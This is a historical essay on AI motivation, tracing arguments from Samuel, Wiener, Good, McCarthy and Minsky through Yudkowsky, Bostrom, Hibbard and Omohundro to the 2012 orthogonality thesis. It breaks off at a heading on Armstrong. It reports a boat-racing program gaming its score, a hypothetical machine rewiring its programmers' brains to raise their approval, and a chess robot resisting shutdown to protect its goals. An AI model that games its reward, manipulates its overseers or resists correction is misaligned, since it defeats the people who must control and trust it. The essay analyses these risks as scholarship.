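Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Some of his colleagues would have questioned whether those were the only options. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, reports that Newell and Simon considered a person no more and no less determinate than a computer. Someone who holds that view can say that people are mechanisms and still have wills, in which case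 being a mechanism would not prove that a computer lacks one.

By 1964 Samuel's program was beating him consistently. He told *Fortune* that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that it used no technique beyond human understanding. He expected later programs to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after somebody had shown them how. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He guessed that building a reasonable copy of a brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimates that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, but the article's own figures, ten billion cells at five cents each and about a hundred one-cent connections per cell, come to only about $10 billion.

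Samuel kept to his position for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), he still described computers as "obedient servants" with no instinctive desires. He complained in the same talk that few AI systems learned anything, so his confidence in their obedience came mostly from experience with programs that did not learn.

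Samuel (1981) also returned to Wiener directly, in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, and accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that the danger of machines did not lie in "an independent will" but in their being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel contrasted this view with Wiener's 1960 article, but much of the article fits it. The bottle factory in the article has no independent will and embodies its owner's failure to say when to stop. Samuel objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener could have agreed that the failing was the owner's, but the owner would still have gone bankrupt.

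The psychologist Ulric Neisser agreed with Samuel that computers lacked deep motives of their own, but this worried him. He told *Fortune* that human activity serves many motives at once, even when a person seems to be concentrating on one thing, whereas a computer works only on its assigned problem. He thought being "shallowly motivated" did no harm in technical work but would matter a great deal if people let computers make social or military decisions. People expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, and Neisser thought a computer could deal only with circumstances its programmer had anticipated.

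### Which side learning programs support

Samuel's description fits the final goal of his own program. Learning changed the weights the program gave to pieces and movement, but the program judged those weights by whether they led to wins. Samuel had chosen that test, and learning never changed it. Wiener was right that the program's tactics and weights were original and that Samuel could not foresee them.

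Samuel's checkers program doesn't settle the argument about danger, because winning was exactly what he wanted. Trouble arises when a score only stands in for what people want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players by about 20% on average without finishing the race. This result fits both Samuel's view that a machine gets its objectives from its programmers and Wiener's warning that it may pursue them in ways they do not want.

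Samuel also assumed that people could imitate the brain only as they came to understand thinking, and that their control would grow with their understanding. That assumption has not held up well. Engineers have since built neural networks with many billions of connections, which a training procedure adjusts automatically, and they do not understand in detail what the resulting networks have learned. They still choose the data and the measure of success, so a network's aims have a human source in a loose sense. But they do not write the rules by which it derives one aim from another, and Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are its programmer's depended on the programmer writing those rules. He was right about checkers programs, but his argument does not extend safely to these networks.

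### Good's condition

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this passage almost always drop the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

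Good seems to have thought that an intelligent machine could be docile but would not necessarily be. If he had thought docility came with intelligence, he would not have needed to make it a condition, and his enthusiasm would be hard to explain if he had thought intelligence ruled it out. He probably expected that people would have to make the machines docile. In 1959 he had said that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

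He said much less about how to do it. Good (1962) had sketched a path from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with a baby's, and then, for a little more money, the baby Newton's. People could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and "ask it to design" a larger and more economical one. The plan assumes that a machine as able as Newton would do what people asked. The 1965 paper has a similar gap, because a machine would have to be docile before anyone could trust its advice on how to control it.

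### McCarthy on obedience

John McCarthy gave artificial intelligence its name and helped Marvin Minsky start the AI laboratory at MIT in the late 1950s. In 1976, when he was at Stanford University, McCarthy wrote comments on a draft paper by Minsky. They include a short but unusually clear account of where a machine's motives would come from.

McCarthy thought that Minsky had relied too much on science fiction. Novelists need a conflict between roughly equal opponents that one person's effort can decide, so they invent machines to fit that plot. In discussing HAL, the computer that turns against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, McCarthy distinguished between a program that gives advice and one that has the power to act. He argued that nobody should give that power to a program they poorly understand if its actions could lead to disaster.

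McCarthy then explained why human motives make a poor model for a machine's. As far as he could see, people usually have no overall goal to which all their other goals remain subordinate. A child may start doing something to win approval, then keep doing it as an adult for its own sake, even when it gets in the way of the original aim. The weight people give to their long-range goals also depends on their physical state, so a tired person may plan the next five years differently. Finally, human motives have many peculiarities because they evolved in conditions very unlike civilisation. McCarthy concluded that building machines with such motives would be both difficult and inappropriate. He preferred to make machines obedient and require them to tell the user the full consequences of every course of action they were considering, which he thought was attainable. He said the dangers would differ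 from the ones in the novels.

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), McCarthy asked which features of human consciousness a robot would need, and argued that it would not need emotions like ours. He disagreed with Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, who had argued in 1981 that sufficiently intelligent robots would automatically have emotions somewhat like those of humans. The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces this part of the paper.

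McCarthy argued that people reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the time, and may reach a conclusion they would have rejected if another idea had come to mind. Emotions, in his account, affect reasoning by controlling which ideas come to mind. Anger, for instance, brings up thoughts about its target and ways to attack it. In humans and other animals this control is partly chemical, and engineers would have to make a special effort to build something similar. They could store a number for the robot's level of fear and use it to select which sentences enter its short-term memory. But he thought a robot could be as intelligent as a person without any such mechanism. If it needed to defend itself against dangerous people, its designers could make that one of its goals and rank it against the others.

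McCarthy's argument supports orthogonality only in part. He gives a reason to think that one human trait, emotional control of attention, can be separated from intelligence, but he sketches a design rather than reporting a working robot. Sloman and Croucher could also have been right about emotions without implying anything about goals, since a robot that felt fear or anger might still have the goal of making paperclips.

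McCarthy repeated his point from 1976 that instrumental goals can take over from the goals they were meant to serve. He believed that this happens in people all the time, and he wanted designers to make sure it never happened in a robot. He treated it as a problem that good design would avoid, and did not discuss what to do about a machine whose goals nobody had written down.

### Minsky on careless design

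Minsky was less confident than McCarthy that people could tell a machine what they wanted. He explained why in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. Two versions survive, both dated 1 October 1984. One is titled *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*. The other, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, is marked as considerably revised.

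In both versions, Minsky predicts that programmers will stop spelling out procedures. They will instead express their intentions, in ways such as gestures and examples, to programs that work out the details. He warns that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they risk finding out too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. Like Wiener, he cites *The Monkey's Paw* and the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop.

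Minsky also thinks that people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but can't quite express it. They imagine an inner self whose wishes are clear and only hard to put into words. He writes that "we simply aren't made that way". The revised version is blunter and adds, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous."

Minsky sees the greatest danger in programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. He thinks people will be tempted to build them, partly to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. He writes that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. His examples all come from fiction, a habit McCarthy had criticised in 1976, and they illustrate the danger without showing how likely it is. The two versions also differ on where a machine's own goals might come from. In one, Vinge's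 villain, a program called the Mailman, has motives of its own. In the revised version, Minsky says that it "evolves" new ambitions, and he softens the remark about machines putting their goals first with "as it were".

McCarthy and Minsky agreed that human motives are tangled. McCarthy inferred that engineers should give machines simpler ones. Minsky noticed that the orders would still come from people with tangled motives, so even a perfectly obedient machine might not have clear orders to follow. McCarthy's requirement that the machine describe the consequences of its plans partly addresses this problem, because people can often recognise what they want even if they cannot define it beforehand. This could work for a program that proposes three routes for a new road, but it would work less well for Wiener's war machine, whose operators would have minutes to decide, or for a plan too complicated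 for anyone to follow.

### Whether intelligence would bring goodness

In these works, none of the main writers predicted that intelligence alone would make a machine good. Wiener expected intelligence to weaken obedience, but he did not suggest that a disobedient machine would be kinder than its owner. Minsky discussed benevolent machines, but he used the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, whose purpose is to protect people from themselves, as an example of machines that put their own goals ahead of ours.

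Most of these researchers assumed that a machine's motives would come from the way people built or instructed it. This view is close to implementation dependence, and Samuel and Wiener could both have accepted it in 1960. But the researchers disagreed about what would follow. Samuel expected any machine that worked properly to obey, McCarthy thought designers could achieve obedience, and Good made obedience a condition of success. Wiener and Minsky thought a machine could follow its instructions exactly and still ruin the person who gave them.

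These writers should not all be counted as early believers in the orthogonality thesis, because it covers every possible mind and they were discussing machines that engineers might build. They also did not set out the case for moral convergence and then reject it. Their silence shows at most that they did not rely on moral convergence. Some later writers did rely on it, including a few who later became the best-known defenders of orthogonality.

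## How early AI safety writers gave up the belief that a superintelligence would be moral, 1996 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known defenders of the orthogonality thesis, at first believed in moral convergence. In 1996, aged seventeen, he told the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would carry humanity beyond its biological limits, that superintelligent machines would be ethical. Five years later he no longer expected this to happen by itself, so he published a near-book-length guide to making them ethical. Many of his messages from those years survive. They mostly agree with the account he wrote in 2008, but his views changed more gradually than he remembered.

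### Why the "Powers" would be ethical

In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message of 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) defended the claim that "the Powers will be ethical", where a Power was a mind far beyond human understanding. He started from the fact that ordinary goals depend on one another. For example, a man crosses a room to fetch a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop an itch. It is useful for him to question each goal's justification, because if he already has a tissue he needn't cross the room.

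A person who keeps asking why he wants something eventually reaches a goal that evolution or his upbringing gave him, such as avoiding an itch. Yudkowsky thought these last goals had no justification, so he expected a mind that questioned everything to look for a goal that justified itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life, compared it to a First Cause, and saw no reason for it to vary between observers. He thought a superintelligence that hadn't found it yet would adopt the interim goal of looking for it, as he had done himself.

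Yudkowsky qualified this conclusion by writing that the Power would be ethical "depending on the ability" of such a goal to override any goals its builders had put in. His belief in moral convergence also led him to advise against giving machines anything like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, a safeguard he thought might backfire.

The weak step in the argument is from "this goal has no justification" to "a Power would give it up". The man with the itch has no deeper reason for wanting it to stop, but he still blows his nose. Yudkowsky gave no reason why greater intelligence would lead a mind to abandon an unjustified goal.

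### The case in which nothing matters

By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more ambitious argument, which was meant to prove that people ought to build a superintelligence even if they knew nothing about ethics. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). With the assumption about motivation written out, it runs as follows:

1. Either some outcomes are really better than others, or none is.
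2. If none is, no choice is right or wrong, so nothing is lost by building a superintelligence.
3. People can therefore plan as if some outcomes are better, even if they don't know which.
4. Humans have failed to settle which outcomes are better, so they need a superintelligence to find out.
5. A superintelligence that knows what is right will do it.
6. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

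Under this argument, people who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity had no moral grounds for objecting, because either the machine would do so because it was right, or nothing was right or wrong, including extinction.

The second and third steps rely on an expected-value argument that a planner can ignore the possibility that nothing matters. Suppose plan A is worth 50 and plan B is worth 30 if anything matters, and both are worth nothing if nothing does. If there is a 90% chance that something matters, the plans have expected values of 45 and 27. If the chance is 10%, the values are 5 and 3. Plan A has the higher expected value either way. Yudkowsky put this argument into logical notation in a message of 24 February 1999, where he described an AI that starts with no goals and acts as if some goal has value, because the alternative "cancels out".

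In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky placed the main flaw in the fifth step. He had thought of "should" as a pure force that makes a mind act, so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. Without noticing, he had assumed that "right" means whatever an argument could compel every mind to do. But the two are different. If some trick of logic drove every possible mind to count grains of sand, that wouldn't make counting sand right. And torture could be wrong even if some mind understood everything about it and kept torturing.

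Separating the two ideas shows that the argument left out a possibility. Some outcomes may really be better than others, and a superintelligence may know which ones are better but not care. People could then lose everything by building it, and that loss would not cancel out of any calculation.

Yudkowsky had also replied to the objection, on which Herbert Simon relied, that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone. He argued that similar reasoning would show that nothing exists, since every cause seems to need an earlier cause. Because something does exist, he supposed that values must also start somewhere. He guessed that existence, consciousness and morality were linked mysteries that human minds could not solve, and that the answer might involve new physics. Even if the comparison with causes is sound, it suggests only that a chain of reasons can have a beginning, not that every mind's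 chain begins in the same place.

### Bostrom's objections in 1999

Yudkowsky's confidence had begun to weaken by September 1998. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them "taking us apart for spare atoms". His earlier message had not separated the two claims. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless, and predicted that a superintelligence that became certain of this would stop acting. This helps explain why the possibility didn't frighten him, since he was picturing an idle machine rather than one that kept pursuing a pointless goal.

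Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, challenged Yudkowsky on the same mailing list in February 1999. Bostrom wanted designers to give superintelligent machines respect for human rights as a fundamental value, or final goal. He wrote on 24 February that understanding human morality "is not enough; the will must also be there." He also argued that a believer in objective morality had no reason to object, since a machine that discovered the true morality could replace the values its makers had given it. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept this, but feared that a built-in goal would conflict with the goals the machine reasoned its way to.

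Another member of the list, Billy Brown, expected a self-improving machine to find that some of its fundamental values needed amending and to improve its goal system. In a reply of 25 February, Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?" Like Simon, he thought reasoning could correct a mind's instrumental goals but could not provide a standard for judging its final ones. He accepted that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but thought such changes rarely come from reasoned choice. When Yudkowsky said that his own fundamental value was now to "do what is right", Bostrom answered on 1 March that this sounded almost like "Do what is the best thing to do", which gives an agent no guidance.

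Yudkowsky asked Bostrom to say exactly what a fundamental value was, and Bostrom replied on 3 March with an imaginary robot called RatioBot. RatioBot lives on a computer screen and has two parts. One is a long list that gives a number to every possible state of its world. The other simulates every sequence of ten moves and picks the one that leads to the state with the highest number. A cleverer version, RatioBotII, looks further ahead and sets itself useful subgoals. The list contains the robot's fundamental values, and it stays the same when the planning improves.

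RatioBot expresses the orthogonality idea thirteen years before Bostrom named it. Like the reservoir planner, it gives the idea only limited support, because its world is small enough to list every state. Bostrom admitted that he couldn't say precisely what his own fundamental values were, and he thought AIs of roughly human ability might also have unclear values.

Yudkowsky had meanwhile found a different argument, which didn't depend on whether morality was objective. In a message of 25 February, he now argued that goals were "entirely unnecessary" as a separate part of a mind, because choices could follow directly from its knowledge and habits of reasoning. Bostrom thought this impossible by definition. He wrote on 27 February that intelligent behaviour is purposeful, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals, though it may have no emotions.

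*Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) compares two machines built to the same design. Yudkowsky posted a short summary the same day, which put the argument as "Whack an arbitrary goal and it falls apart." Bostrom's machine starts with the goal of maximising joy, which its programmers have exempted from questioning. Yudkowsky's has reasons for its goals scattered through everything it knows. The machines behave alike at first, but then each redesigns how it makes decisions. Bostrom's machine may take its unexplained goal for a leftover from a bad design and fail to carry it over, whereas Yudkowsky's can rebuild its goals from the reasons for them.

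This is a serious objection to the stability of some goals. If it were true in general, it would count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, though it would not imply that stable minds are kind. But Yudkowsky's example depends on a machine that makes a mistake while rewriting itself. A more competent machine could notice that the redesign would delete the goal and refuse to go ahead.

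### The search for a fallback

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the decisive doubt to 2000, when it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could answer that in a meaningless world it would be neither right to respect their wishes nor wrong to ignore them. But these people would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and he had thought that nobody could justifiably object to his. He was also uneasy about Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work and would presumably prefer not to die whether or not life had meaning.

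Doubt about whether anything is objectively right can change which plan is better, so a planner can no longer ignore the case where nothing is. Suppose plan A carries a serious risk of killing everyone. It scores 50 if something is objectively right and −100, judged by people's own preferences, if nothing is. Plan B scores 30 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the chance that something is objectively right is 90%, plan A's expected score is 45 − 10 = 35 and plan B's is 27. If the chance is 50%, plan A's is 25 − 50 = −25 and plan B's is 15.

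Yudkowsky set out to specify a fallback morality for a machine that found no purpose in logic alone. He had expected a small fix, but he had to say what the machine should value in terms a programmer could use, without appealing to a mysterious rightness. He recalls that morality gradually became less mysterious to him as he worked.

His messages from 2000 confirm the main change. On 6 September he still wrote that if objective morality existed, a machine's original goals would "get junked anyway", but he now also had a plan in case it didn't. On 14 September he said that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". By 6 November he had admitted to being "somewhat cavalier" about safety, mostly because he had assumed by default that objective morality existed, and said he had got over this.

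The messages also partly conflict with the story he told in 2008, in which his views barely changed from 1997 to 2000, until one small question undid them. He had doubted human survival in 1998, and by March 1999 he was saying that he had "decoupled" the machine's interim goals from objective morality. The fallback also looks much like a proposal Bostrom had made to him eighteen months earlier, that the machine should have decent values from the start and could replace them if it discovered better ones. In 2008 he credited his own perfectionism. Bostrom's objections may have contributed, though the messages don't prove it.

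Others on the list questioned where a machine's goals could come from. Hal Finney argued that choosing requires some way of ranking the options, so a system choosing its own goals would be like "proving your own axioms" in mathematics (quoted by Yudkowsky, 5 September). Yudkowsky was reassured by his own history. He had moved from having only interim goals to a divided system, and he expected that a machine built on the same model could maintain that system steadily. Samantha Atkins (2000) replied that he had "all kinds of internal machinery" that an AI would lack, so his own development was little evidence of where a machine would end up. Her objection applies equally to his 1996 argument, which assumed that every intelligent mind would share a thoughtful human's dissatisfaction with unjustified goals.

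### Creating Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) in June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that benefit people, don't harm them, and stay that way however intelligent they become. This ruled out any method that relied on the machine being stupid or misinformed, since the method would stop working on a more intelligent machine.

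Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems: getting a machine to make a particular decision correctly, building one that can learn what is friendly, and building one that wants to learn it. He thought only the third was unique to this field. A machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would be good at learning, and the more intelligent it was, the better it could learn about human values, "if the AI wants to acquire Friendliness". In 1996 he had expected a machine to develop this desire by becoming intelligent, but he now thought its designers would have to build the desire in before its intelligence could help.

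Yudkowsky still hoped that a machine could become morally wiser than its makers. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A friendly machine could settle the quarrel by finding out which side was safer. He also described an ideal machine that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and he listed "fundamental philosophical errors" by the programmers among the things a cautious designer should expect. But he had come to think that a machine would make moral progress only if its design led it to care about the considerations that move people when they argue about ethics.

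The position amounts to implementation dependence, and it preserved part of his old dislike of the Laws of Robotics. *What is Friendly AI?*, a shorter introduction, rejects piling up safeguards against a machine's own wishes and describes the task as building "a nature". On this view, the designers have already failed if the machine stops wanting to be friendly.

### The dispute over smiling faces

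Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that designers had to give machines good values, but thought that machines could learn them. In 2001 he proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that they would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

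Yudkowsky thought an AI that sets out to make humans smile could end in disaster. He described the danger in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) and again in a later chapter on AI and global risk. Suppose engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligence then acts to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Richard Loosemore quotes the main exchanges in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

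Many rules can fit the same examples. Suppose every photograph in the training set shows a person, and the smiling ones all have upturned mouths. A network that learns "happy person" and one that learns "upturned curve below two dots" could both label every photograph correctly, and engineers couldn't tell them apart by testing on similar photographs. The difference appears only when a powerful machine begins to make things unlike anything in the photographs, and a machine searching for the easiest way to satisfy its rule would tend to make such things. Yudkowsky added that excluding toy faces wouldn't be enough, because the machine would then fill the galaxy with as many real smiling faces as it could make.

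Hibbard objected that the story made two incompatible assumptions, that the machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy and that it was "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". Loosemore believes most lay readers would agree with him.

The objection succeeds if the machine's general knowledge also determines its goal, but it fails if the goal is whatever the fixed network rewards. In the second case, the machine could correctly distinguish molecular smileys from people and still make smileys because the network rewards them. Hibbard's original proposal was to build the trained values into the machine, which naturally suggests the second case.

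Hibbard had a better reply, which was to keep training the network. In 2004 he replaced his first proposal with a two-layer design, in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's concept of happiness, and the corrected concept would guide its behaviour. When they argued again in June 2006, Yudkowsky maintained that the problem was general to learning from labelled examples and rewards. Hibbard answered on 15 June, "you are not demonstrating a general problem". Yudkowsky had shown that success in training does not guarantee the intended goal, but not that every method of training would fail. Neither had run an experiment, and Yudkowsky's analogy, about a network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather, came from a story that he conceded might be apocryphal.

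Yudkowsky had agreed that it would be "an extremely good idea" for an AI to check its plans with its programmers, but warned that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't check with them before doing so. The answer depends on how the designers specified approval. If they made it a score to be maximised, rewiring is an effective way to raise it. If they required approval before any plan was carried out, the rewiring plan would be rejected. Loosemore is right that designers needn't choose the first version, but with the second they would still have to define "plan" and "approval" so that the machine couldn't satisfy the wording in some unwelcome way.

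In the smiling-face dispute, Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about how reliably people could train a machine to have the goal they intended. Hibbard wanted a machine that valued human happiness, and Yudkowsky feared one that valued pictures of smiling faces. Both assumed that training would determine which goal the machine had, so their dispute doesn't directly test whether a superintelligence could have any goal.

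### Why a machine would keep its goals

Bostrom's 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, best known for its paperclips, also discusses whether a kind machine would stay kind. He answered with the reasoning behind his question to Billy Brown. A person who sincerely wants to help a friend won't choose to become someone who wants to hurt her, because he can see that this would be bad for her. Similarly, Bostrom expected that a superintelligence whose highest goal was to help people would not deliberately give up that goal, so he thought it crucial to get its first goals right. He also thought a superintelligence would do ethics better than people, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. But he didn't infer that it would act on its ethical conclusions, and he recommended giving it friendly motives.

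In *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at a conference in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the argument to machines with almost any goal. He imagined an AI that loves books and considers a change that would make it enjoy burning them. The AI judges the change by its current values, foresees that it would burn many books, and takes care to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to an AI that loves burning books. If it is correct, an intelligent machine will tend to protect its goals whether they are good or bad, which makes moral convergence less likely. The argument is also a reply to the worry Yudkowsky had raised in 1999, at least for a machine competent enough to predict what a redesign would do.

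Omohundro also described several other instrumental goals that Bostrom later listed, such as self-preservation. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them. He allowed for exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals if storing them used up scarce resources, or if the change made its threats more believable to an enemy.

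Loosemore accuses Omohundro of believing that every AI will become a "gobbling psychopath" however well people design it. But the passage he quotes begins with the words "Without special precautions", so it doesn't support the accusation. A fairer criticism is that many real systems may not fit Omohundro's description of an agent that ranks all outcomes consistently and works out the consequences of changing itself. Omohundro also doesn't say how closely a system has to fit that description before the drives appear.

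### Arguments that would move any mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky drew a general lesson from his 1997 mistake. His blog essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* started from the observation that a mind is a physical system, and that hearing an argument changes it in some way. For any argument, however irresistible it seems, one can describe a system that responds to it differently. Another essay from the same month added that possible minds vary enormously, so a claim about all of them is very likely to be false.

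He applied the point to logic as well as morals. A mind that doesn't already infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B" cannot be argued into doing so, because any argument would rely on inferences of that kind. He concluded that an argument, logical or moral, can be sound without being able to persuade every possible mind, but he didn't conclude that logic is arbitrary.

This refutes the fifth step if "a superintelligence" means any possible mind. But a defender of moral convergence can answer that the claim was only ever about highly intelligent minds, and that a system that can't follow a simple inference is no counterexample because it isn't intelligent. Yudkowsky would need to show that a mind can be indifferent to moral arguments alone, leaving the rest of its reasoning intact, and that doesn't follow from minds being physical.

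### Those who still expected machines to become moral

Several of Yudkowsky's contemporaries were not persuaded, for different reasons. Billy Brown argued in February 1999 that a machine's morality would develop out of the one people gave it. He thought that if posthumans ended up with a morality that people disliked, it would be because "our own values naturally lead to that position", and that people of equal intelligence and experience might agree with it. Bostrom replied that competition among machines might instead favour selfish ones, and that people were entitled to expect better than to be annihilated by them. Brown's view assumes that a machine starts with good values, so it allows for intelligent machines that start with bad values and keep them.

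In September 2000 Michael Lorrey suggested, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted and answered, that an AI would quickly grasp that it owed its existence to its makers and still needed their help. Jon Reeves asked why a machine would want to be *un*friendly, given that most thinking beings value diversity. Yudkowsky replied to Reeves that the machine needn't be hostile, and might merely see no important difference between people and other useful matter. A participant in the thread *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* held that the machine's "TRUE goal" would be the truth, and hoped that it would keep friendliness in mind along the way. Lorrey, Reeves and this participant named attitudes that many intelligent humans have, but they didn't explain why a mind with a different origin would share them.

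Hibbard said more about how machines would become moral. In *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002), he predicted that if machines' values were for human happiness, they would "evolve ethical and moral systems" from the values that guide their learning, and especially from their social life with humans. His prediction depended on a suitable goal, and he was worried enough about unsuitable ones to want governments to regulate AI. He criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics, and Yudkowsky answered that criticism in a message of May 2003.

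J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser gave the most developed arguments that a superintelligence would be moral. Hall wrote in *Beyond AI* (2007) that human morality evolved because groups whose members can trust one another do better than groups of cheats. He thought machines able to look far ahead would have similar reasons to behave well, and he hoped they would become morally better than people, though he also wanted designers to build in a conscience. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation helps with almost any goal, so ethical behaviour should attract any sufficiently intelligent agent. He was using instrumental convergence, which Omohundro had used to explain why machines might be dangerous, as a reason to expect them to be good.

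The argument from cooperation is stronger than the appeal to gratitude or diversity because it doesn't assume that a machine shares any human feelings. It is compatible with the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, since a paperclip maximiser could trade honestly and keep its promises to get more paperclips. But such a machine would cooperate only while it had something to gain. *Creating Friendly AI* had advised designers not to rely on such gains, because a machine with sufficiently advanced technology of its own might not need anything people could offer.

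## The 2012 thesis and the arguments that such minds are possible

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which the journal *Minds and Machines* published in May 2012. He had expressed the idea thirteen years earlier through his imaginary RatioBot, but the paper separated it from any forecast about the machines people would build. The paper argues for the thesis in only a few pages. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a longer defence in 2013. Both considered which minds could exist, and Armstrong also considered which ones people could build. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

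### Bostrom's reasoning

Bostrom begins by warning against reading human motives into machines. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but an observer who saw both brains might not know which was whose, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He also borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed an insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, which even a giant insect would notice. Somebody who expects a superintelligence to find paperclips boring may likewise be treating boringness as a property of paperclips, which any mind would notice.

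Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be much stranger than an alien. An alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also care about its reputation. A machine need not care about any of these things for their own sake. This removes one reason to expect machines to have familiar goals, but it doesn't show that every unfamiliar goal is possible. The argument is also weaker for a machine copied from a human brain, which Bostrom says might inherit human motives.

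Bostrom then defines intelligence narrowly, as skill in prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He illustrates the definition with an imaginary man from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner who schedules all his painful dental work for Tuesdays.

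Bostrom prefers the narrow definition because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system could be unreasonable by any standard and still change the world. The definition also makes the thesis easier to defend, since it leaves out the faculty that some opponents expect to correct a mind's goals. They can define "intelligence" to include that faculty, but a machine without it would plan just as well.

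Bostrom then turns to David Hume, who held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth and still do nothing about it. Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if he was wrong:

1. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but a stronger standing desire, say for paperclips, could override them.
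2. An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
3. Somebody might build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, and could make it pursue any goal.

He makes a similar point about moral facts. Even if everyone who fully understands such facts is motivated to act on them, a mind could reason perfectly about how to achieve its goals and still lack a faculty needed to fully understand those facts.

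Bostrom offers these as ways the thesis could still hold, not as proof that it does. The second is the hardest to defend, because one would expect a superintelligence to learn at least as much about ethics as human philosophers have. Bostrom could answer that it would know everything philosophers say without forming the kind of belief that moves them, but then he needs some reason to think that it could have the knowledge without the belief. The third depends least on human psychology, though it needs an example of such a system.

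*The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the thesis and puts the probability that it is true near 50%. According to the essay, if some things are objectively worth pursuing, a sufficiently clever machine would realise this, and if it were "really rational" it would start pursuing them. The argument assumes moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and also that a clever enough machine would be really rational. Under Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, the second assumption is unsupported unless someone shows that an excellent planner must also be rational in this fuller sense.

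### Armstrong's narrower thesis

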